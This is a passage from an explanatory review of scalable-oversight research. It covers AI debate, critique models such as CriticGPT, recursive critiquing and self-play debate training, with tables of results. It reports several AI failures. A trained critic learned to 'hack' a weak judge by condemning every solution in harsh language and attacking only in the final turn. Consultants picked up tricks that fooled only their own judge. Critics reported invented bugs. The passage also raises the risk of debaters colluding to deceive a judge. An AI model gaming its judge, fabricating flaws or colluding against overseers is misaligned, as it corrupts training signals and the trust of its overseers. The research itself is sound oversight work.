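| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse | – |
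| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

Kenton and colleagues think the results for the two middle judges are the most informative about scalable oversight. Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. One of the middle two gained a little from debate, and the other showed no clear gain. A *p*-value of 0.037 is also weak evidence given how many comparisons the researchers made.

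Changing the debate format had little effect. Judges did about as well after one turn as after three, and about as well with one draft per speech as with four. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict made no difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's reasoning crowded out the better reasoning in the debate. They also suspect that training put debate at a disadvantage, because companies tune models to answer questions and rarely to judge arguments. If so, training models to judge might help, but they didn't test this.

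Khan and colleagues had found that better debaters made judges more accurate when the judges couldn't read the story. This trend was also weaker when nothing was hidden. The five debaters differed less in persuasiveness, and judges were about equally accurate with all of them. Arguing for the right answer was still easier than arguing for a wrong one.

### Letting the AI choose its side

Consultancy does poorly partly because the consultant is assigned a side. On its own, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. A judge who always believed it would therefore be right 84% of the time in Roger's open consultancy, but only 50% of the time in the assigned version.

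Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would give by itself and the other has to oppose it. They reused the existing consultancies and debates in which the model's assigned answer happened to match its own choice.

Open debate did not make judges more accurate overall. When judges could not see the articles, they were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. When nothing was hidden from them, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, and weaker judges were less accurate in debate.

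But judges made different mistakes in the two formats. In open consultancy, they believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected a few more right answers and many more wrong ones. If developers use the verdicts for training, a judge who accepts a model's mistakes will reward the model for repeating them.

### A score that counts accepted mistakes

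Accuracy can hide this difference, so Elasky and colleagues used a measure called macro-F1 in their May 2026 study. Their judge reads a proposed answer and labels it correct or incorrect. Each label has a precision (how many of the answers given that label deserve it) and a recall (how many of the answers that deserve it get it). The two combine into a score between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

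Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect", so both labels count equally even if most answers are correct. Here are two invented judges marking 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0.375 |
| Can sometimes spot a wrong answer | 40 | 20 | 60% | 0.583 |

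A gain of one point means an increase of 0.01.

### Five pairings

Elasky and colleagues compare debate with open consultancy. In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution and a critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model judges the solution. In open consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

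The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce exactly the right output. Hidden tests determined whether each program was correct, and puzzle answers had to match a known grid.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
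| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

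In the first three pairings, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct ones as before.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, describes one of these cases. The task was to build a tree of *n* connected nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total *s*. The proposer's program ruled out totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the problem's sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the total can't be less than 5, and rejected the program.

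Julian Michael objected in a comment that macro-F1 might inflate debate's scores. The metric rewards using both labels, and a one-sided consultancy makes judges more likely to answer "correct", so even two judges guessing at random could get different scores. In a June 2026 update and the discussion below it, Elasky and colleagues calculated that, for the larger Qwen pairing, random verdicts with the same acceptance rates as the actual judges would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about one point. Plain accuracy also rose in the three successful pairings, by 7.6 points for Qwen and by almost 11 for Gemini and Opus.

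The size of the Qwen gain is less secure. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to build its own test of the program. Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, and separately replaced the judge with the same model as the debaters:

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
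| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The debate scores hardly change. About half the original gain came from instructions that made the weaker judge worse at consultancy, so Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable figure for this pairing. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions, so those gains may be inflated too.

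### A critic worth listening to, and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this was not enough to meet the first condition. Models that solved 60% to 74% of problems classified solutions with 76% to 91% accuracy. Debaters in the unsuccessful pairings had this advantage too, but their judges could already classify solutions about as well as the critic. Compared with a judge who saw only the solution, the critic's macro-F1 was 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pairing and slightly lower in the gpt-oss pairing. In the successful pairings, judges who heard the critic came within three points of the critic's score.

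For the second condition, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had worked through its own check. In the three successful pairings, judges worked through their own check at least 88% of the time in both consultancy and debate. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate, and the smallest Qwen judge did so 67% of the time in consultancy and 53% in debate.

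In one gpt-oss debate, a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote out a table of checks, but the row for zero relied on a special case that didn't exist in the program. The judge then confidently dismissed the objection.

Five pairings are too few to establish either condition as a rule. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the data can't show which one matters. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the whole pattern. Every judge came from the same model family as its critic, so the two may have shared blind spots.

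The June update also casts some doubt on the second condition. The larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right, but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which accounts for some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Yet by their measure, this judge had done its own checking in 98% of the debates it got right, so a judge can evidently work through a check and still defer to the critic on the result.

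### Removing the rebuttals

The judge doesn't seem to need any more of the debate than the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues showed judges only the solution and that message, those in the successful pairings gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and their scores didn't change significantly.

The June update adds competition mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, with the debater named first and the judge second.

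| Task | Models | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen 122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen 35B, 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
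| Mathematics | Qwen 122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen 35B, 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight, because debate also beat consultancy on mathematics for the larger Qwen pairing and gpt-oss. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well with only the solution as it did with debate. Its score fell when it also saw the proposer's defence, and adding the critic only brought the score back up. Compared with a judge who sees only the solution, debate raised the score by more than two points in four of the eight cases.

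The benefit doesn't come simply from giving the judge more to read. Elasky and colleagues had two independent consultants each defend their own solution to the programming problems. The larger Qwen judge did not do significantly better than with a single consultant, and the smaller one did 5.6 points worse.

Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates aren't adversarial. Rebuttals may have been useless because neither side was trying to mislead the judge, so there were no lies to expose. But Kenton and colleagues' debaters had to defend wrong answers, and extra turns didn't help their judges either. Neither group trained its debaters, who may not have known how to use the later turns well.

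### When the answer key is wrong

Experiments like these need reliable answer keys. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published an earlier set of debates, some of them on BigCodeBench, a popular programming benchmark. After a debate, judges accepted 90% of the BigCodeBench programs labeled wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced the difference largely to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions.

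One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last. From 1 to 10 January, that is ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but the benchmark marked them wrong. Elasky and colleagues had models review all 1,140 tasks, and the models found at least one flaw in 57% of them.

Mathematics caused a different problem, because the answer key covers only the final answer. Models often reached the right number through reasoning that made no sense. A critic that exposed the bad reasoning would lead the judge to a verdict that was scored as wrong. This may be one reason the gains on mathematics were small.

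### Widening the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseer becomes weaker relative to the AI it oversees. They had models of many strengths play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent. One game was debate, where the judge was the guard and the debaters argued for assigned answers over three rounds. In the other three, the guard tried to find the secret killer in a group, spot hidden flaws in code, or stop a simulated AI from escaping.

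Engels and colleagues gave each model separate Elo ratings as guard and as opponent, and compared both with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In their main debate test, on questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but were not rated higher as debaters. They expected this, since a better debater can also argue better for the wrong answer. The result suggests that improving the judge matters more than limiting the debaters, although on one set of reading questions neither rating changed much with general capability.

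They then used the fitted lines to estimate how oversight would work across a general gap of 400 points, which is large enough that people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 72% of the time will both work only about 52% of the time.

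At a gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. These rates aren't comparable, because a judge choosing at random wins half of all debates, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Debate's rate is therefore hardly better than guessing, though Elasky and colleagues cite it as the highest of the four. Success in all four games generally falls as the gap grows.

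This is an extrapolation from simple games between prompted models, and it assumes that the fitted lines continue. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters oppose each other, although capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Researchers are still studying where debate fails, for example in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

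### How weak a judge can be

A judge can be too weak to benefit from debate or too strong to need it. Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B couldn't make good use of the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B gained little from debate, or did worse with it, when the debaters were copies of themselves.

The judge's accuracy when working alone doesn't show where it falls between these extremes. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved well over half of its programming problems and gained almost nothing. Checking a specific objection can be much easier than solving the problem, as in the tree example, where the judge only had to add three small numbers. A large gap in general ability may therefore matter less on tasks where a critic can find an objection that is easy to check, and Engels and colleagues' ratings don't measure this difference between tasks.

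The successful judges also did little better than their critics, so a developer who trusted the critic could get almost the same labels by asking it directly. The judge is there in case the critic is mistaken or dishonest. Elasky and colleagues did not instruct any critic to deceive, yet the larger Qwen judge still did badly when its critic was mistaken.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both of their conditions on a small set of labelled examples before relying on debate for a new kind of task. Developers can do this for programming contests, but for a research plan or a long experiment they would first need some other way to find out which answers were right.

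## Language models that write critiques

Elasky and colleagues' judges got almost all of their benefit from the critic's first message. A model that writes only that message is much simpler to build than a pair of debaters. Irving and colleagues' original debate proposal also starts with a system that gives answers and points out the flaws in them. But a person may be unable to tell whether a supposed flaw is real, so someone has to look for flaws in that criticism, and so on. Debate is the natural limit of this sequence, of which a critic performs only the first step.

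In the comparison between debate and complexity classes, an answer followed by a single critique corresponds to the two-round game, which is one level above NP. The judge has to tell good objections from bad ones but doesn't have to find them.

### Flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. The models learned by imitating human-written critiques. The same model wrote both summaries and critiques, so any knowledge available for writing a summary should also have been available for criticising it.

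In the main experiment, paid reviewers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone and others saw eight critiques from the model. Each set included one summary that a person had deliberately made misleading, with a flaw that was hard to spot.

| Measure | Alone | With model critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's summaries in which reviewers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
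| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that reviewers found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of those criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Overall, reviewers found about 50% more flaws with help, and took little extra time. The last three rows are the best evidence, because the person who judged the criticisms had planted the flaw and so knew what was wrong. Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws. Most of the additional flaws they found were minor, and most were omissions.

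Finding more flaws also doesn't guarantee that people will judge answers more accurately. Earlier in the project, Saunders and colleagues asked people to pick the better of two answers and checked their choices against the combined judgment of five unaided people. Critiques written by people made a single reviewer more accurate, but critiques written by the model helped only slightly, and that improvement could have been due to chance.

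### Producing, recognising and explaining

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and compared three ways of choosing between them:

- **Producing:** take one of the two at random.
- **Recognising:** have the model estimate how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and take the one with the lower estimate.
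- **Explaining:** have the model write a critique of each answer and a person rate how serious the flaw is, then take the answer with the less serious flaw.

The score is how often the chosen answer beats an answer picked at random from the same two, with a tie counting as half a win. Producing an answer without choosing therefore scores 0.5. A perfect chooser scores 0.75, because half the time the random pick is the same answer and so ties. With *N* answers, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2*N*).

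Suppose a model's estimates identify the better answer 80% of the time and its critiques do so 70% of the time (both figures are invented). If each is scored as 0.25 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the share of cases in which it identifies the better answer, the estimates score 0.65 and the critiques 0.60. The gap of 0.05 roughly measures what the model can detect but not put into words.

Models were better at recognising flaws than explaining them on summaries and a logic puzzle, but the reverse was true on addition and reading questions. For summaries, the gap was about the same in large models as in small ones. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may detect flaws they don't mention.

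The size of the gap between recognising flawed answers and explaining their flaws is hard to interpret. A model may recognise a bad summary from its careless writing style, without knowing of any particular flaw. Explaining also has an advantage, because a person checks every critique and the model can try objections it isn't sure of. But if some of the gap is real, training on critiques will let through bad answers that the model could have identified. Debate has the same problem, since a debater can only win with a flaw it can describe.

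### Bugs planted in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to programs that ChatGPT had written for its users' requests. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that they trained mostly on bugs planted by people:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to one of ChatGPT's programs and checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
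2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. The contractor ranks this description against three critiques from models.
4. A second model learns to predict such rankings, and the critic trains to score well with it.

Planting bugs gave the contractors a known bug to check the critiques against. Without one, they agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

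For comparison, other contractors reviewed the code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own mistakes. ChatGPT's own mistakes are closer to real use, but a person had already caught each of them, so they were probably easier for people to find. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think some people could do better than the model, but these were the contractors OpenAI used.

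CriticGPT's main weakness was that it reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also nonexistent ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing one by its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. They did not know which balance would be best for training an assistant.

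Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft mainly filtered its suggestions, often deleting comments but less often adding any. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented problems, and they were more thorough than those of contractors working alone.

The contractors' editing is a better test of supervision than the preference figures, because raters who compared critiques had a description of the known bug, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. Contractors editing a draft had to decide for themselves which comments to believe, and they removed some but not all of the false ones.

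OpenAI also ran the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data, using answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater read the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference comes from the critic selecting which answers to send back, which is useful in itself. But reading the critiques may also have swayed some raters toward a lower rating. McAleese and colleagues did not train an assistant on the corrected ratings, so it's unknown whether the critic would have improved ChatGPT.

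### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A critic can correctly reject a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. Researchers can detect this only if they know where the real flaws are. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had experts check long answers in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language.

For the programming set, GPT-4 wrote arguments about whether each of 648 programs worked. Programmers found problems in half of the arguments that reached the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues also measured how well human programmers do at several related tasks:

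| Task | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Decide whether a program works | 98.4% |
| Decide whether an argument about a program reaches the right verdict | 92.2% |
| Explain the flaw in an argument with the wrong verdict | 59.6% |
| Explain the flaw in an argument with the right verdict | 26.4% |

The last two figures are low partly because a model graded each explanation against another expert's, and two experts can notice different problems. Still, models showed a similar difference. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o told sound solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini did, but it was much worse at identifying the error.

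These models are nearly two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current critics perform. The distinction still matters for training, because developers who reward a critic whenever its verdict is right may reward bad reasons half the time. The last row suggests that even experts would often fail to notice the bad reasons.

### Critiques of critiques

Saunders and colleagues suggested critics of critics as a next step. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each level of critique is easier to judge than the level below it. In their design, two people answer a question, two others each compare the answers and write a critique, and a fifth person compares the critiques and gives a final answer. Unlike debaters, the participants don't have to oppose each other, so a critic can reject both answers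 or accept one that everybody agrees on.

The researchers used 64 multiple-choice questions of each type. They compared a critique of critiques with a vote among five people because the two take about the same amount of work.

| Questions | One person | Vote of five | Critique of critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 90.6% |
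| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 85.9% |

In every row, critiques of critiques did best, but voting alone accounts for more than half of the improvement. The rest is one to six questions out of 64.

The results were less consistent when people judged a model that was better at the task than they were. On hard mathematics questions, people scored 43.8% alone and the model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 63.3%. People who compared two of the model's answers reached 68.8%, and those who compared two of its critiques reached 70.3%. Accuracy fell to 65.6% when they compared critiques of critiques. It fell at this last step in three of the four combinations of model and subject, so judging did not keep getting easier with each level.

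Models judging their own critiques mostly failed to improve on their first answers. When Qwen2.5-14B was given one right answer and one wrong one, it chose the right one in its critique 55.5% of the time. When both were wrong, it found the right answer 1.1% of the time. Larger models may do better, but a critic that nearly always accepts what two earlier answers agree on will rarely correct a mistake they share.

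### Reviewers who already trust the answer

A critique helps only if the reviewer acts on it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied reviewers who had seen a model's answer and knew that the model was usually right. The researchers tested kinds of help other than critiques, but confirmation bias could also affect a reviewer reading a critique.

In one study, 106 freelancers researched 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, spending about 20 minutes per question. All of them saw an answer from GPT-4, and half also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check the answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, while accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Experts had confirmed that, for each wrong answer, at least one item on the list would probably lead a reviewer towards the right answer. After their research, participants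 were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

In the other study, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 before answering questions themselves. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest, not a significant difference. But they did better than the rest on questions the model got wrong, the cases a supervisor most needs to catch.

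Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' 2022 chat experiment. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from people who answered when they knew the subject and otherwise accepted what the model told them. This isn't conclusive, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations.

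### Without the reply

In the holiday example, a traveller with only a critic would rule out Bali because of the passport and never hear about the expedited service.

In a debate, an opponent can expose an invented flaw, and a debater who overlooks a real one gives up a chance to win. The argument that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its approach, depends on these incentives. CriticGPT had no opponent, and its reward came from predicted ratings, so if raters had consistently believed a certain kind of false objection, training would have encouraged it.

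Planted bugs partly make up for this, because the contractor knows the flaw and can mark down a critique that misses it. But people can only plant flaws they understand, so for work beyond their understanding they would have to judge the critique without that help.

Critique probably still loses little in practice compared with debate. Reviewers can check many objections directly, by running a program or searching a text. Elasky and colleagues' judges did about as well without the rebuttals. For code, a critic may not even need a judge. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward critics for feedback that helps another model correct its programs. Debate's guarantee assumes near-optimal play, which no experiment with language models has established, so developers who choose critique aren't giving up a guarantee they already have.

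The models that wrote critiques for Elasky and colleagues had not been trained as critics and weren't trying to mislead anyone. Training could teach a critic which false objections a judge will believe. Saunders and colleagues also tried a simple form of debate with one answer and one critique. They used the model's own estimate of how helpful the critique was to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. Choosing the best critique from a larger set improved the results, but they levelled off below what the model achieved by judging the summaries directly. One possible reason is that the model preferred critiques of trivial faults.

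Critique leaves out the reply that a debate would include, which matters more when the judge can't check an objection alone. If the objection is a test case that a program fails, the judge can run the program and needs no reply. But an objection to a research plan may be true and important, true but unimportant, or false, and a judge who can't tell which can ask only the critic.

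## Training debaters by self-play

Irving and colleagues proposed using debate to provide the reward for training, but most debaters in later experiments had never trained on a debate. Researchers told an already trained model to debate, or picked the best of several speeches, and then measured how often the judge was right. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that this work had made supervisors more accurate, but that the goal is to train models to answer more accurately.

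Prompted models are also under no pressure to exploit the judge. Suppose one speech in a thousand happens to contain something that fools the judge. With prompted debaters, that speech barely affects the average result. In training, it earns a high reward, so the model writes more speeches like it, and eventually the same trick may appear in nearly every debate.

Arcadia Alignment points out that training can improve a model's answers even if the judge makes many mistakes, as long as its verdicts are informative on average.

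### One model in two roles

The August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues uses a simple version of the training loop. A single model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution.

1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
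4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring solutions and critiques more likely.

The two rewards always add up to one, apart from penalties for breaking the rules, so this is a constant-sum game. The judge's weights stay frozen. To assign credit to individual turns, the algorithm picks a turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and samples several versions of that turn. Each version leads to its own verdict.

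Since only Alice's first solution matters after training, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues the case as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that Bob may lie, as long as Alice's solutions improve. They also assume that the model isn't already so misaligned that its two copies would work together to fool the judge.

### First attempts on hidden stories

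Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt at Anthropic in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one speech about a QuALITY story without seeing the other's speech. The judge saw only the speeches. The reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers. Unlike in the loop above, the judge was also trained, using the correct answers to some of the 1,586 training questions.

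Training made the debaters more persuasive, and picking the best of several speeches made them even more persuasive. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge, trained on the same questions without speeches, stayed at about 67%.

Those figures average over the same set of weaker and stronger debaters, so the increase comes from training the judge. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, and suspected that the models weren't yet capable enough.

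Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael found such a link a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, with a much larger model, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge. They first tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier studies, because the standard model was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. They again hid the QuALITY stories from the judge.

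The debater first learned to imitate speeches by people and by GPT-4. It then trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. At each of its turns, the model wrote two speeches for the same side. The program continued the debate from both and recorded how confident the judge ended up in that side's answer. Standard DPO uses only which speech did better, but Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the judge's average confidence was *a* after one speech and *b* after the other, training aimed for the model to prefer the first with probability

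1 / (1 + e^(−7(*a* − *b*))).

If one speech leads to 70% confidence and the other to 50%, the target is about 80%. If the figures are 52% and 50%, the target is only 53%, so small and possibly accidental differences have little influence.

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of debates against the version that had only imitated speeches. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained debater debated each other than when two copies of the imitation-only version did. This difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 10⁻⁶). The debaters never trained on the correct answers.

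Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants. Training made the consultants more convincing but didn't make the judge more accurate. To find out why debate did better, they added two fairer forms of consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer.

| What the judge sees | Accuracy, averaged over training |
| --- | --- |
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
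| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Giving the judge both sides accounts for seven of the nine points between a single consultant and a debate. The other two could come from rebuttals or from differences in how the speakers were trained. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdict.

Training changed debaters and consultants in different ways. Debaters ended up quoting almost twice as many words from the story. Consultants seemed to quote less, although this trend was barely significant. In their second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated what they had quoted in the first. The researchers also tested a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with the new one (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. Some of what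 the consultants had learned apparently worked only on the judge they trained against. Such habits are probably less rewarding when an opponent offers better evidence.

Both studies told each debater which answer to defend, so neither could show whether training makes a model choose better answers.

### Better solutions, worse critiques

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026), Wells, Velja and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on hard questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. One copy of the model proposed its own solution and another criticised it, either once or twice with a rebuttal in between. The judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they also trained the model with the judge but no critic, and separately with the true answers as the reward.

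Accuracy on new problems rose in every run. Models trained by debate ranked between those trained by the other two methods, as the researchers had hoped. With a stronger judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

In the longer debates, however, the weaker judge was right much less often after the first 50 steps, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first and attacked only in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

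The proposer could still improve because only the difference in reward matters. If the judge accepted 10% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones (both figures are invented), almost every solution would lose, but a correct one would be more than three times as likely to win.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, which rewarded the critic for getting solutions rejected, whether or not they were wrong, and always gave it the last word. They describe their results as "signs-of-life". They reported one random seed and had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the model had nearly mastered these problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting the length of its reasoning.

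### Two points higher, and no collapse

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that score but soon passed it.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
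| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the 4.7 points between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers, and debate gained 2.1 of them:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

This percentage is sensitive because both differences are small. Recovery would have been 37% if the single run with true answers had peaked one point higher, and 57% if one point lower. The researchers put the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.9%, but note that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

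More importantly, as training continued past the peak, accuracy fell without a critic but levelled off with debate. The researchers could locate each peak only because they had the answers. A developer without the answers wouldn't know when to stop, and could easily train a model well past its best point.

The difference also shows up in how reliable the judge's verdicts were. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if the verdicts are perfect and 0 if they are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts *TP* correct solutions and *FP* wrong ones, and rejects *TN* wrong solutions and *FN* correct ones, then

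MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

In this invented example, a model writes 70 correct and 30 wrong solutions at two points in its training:

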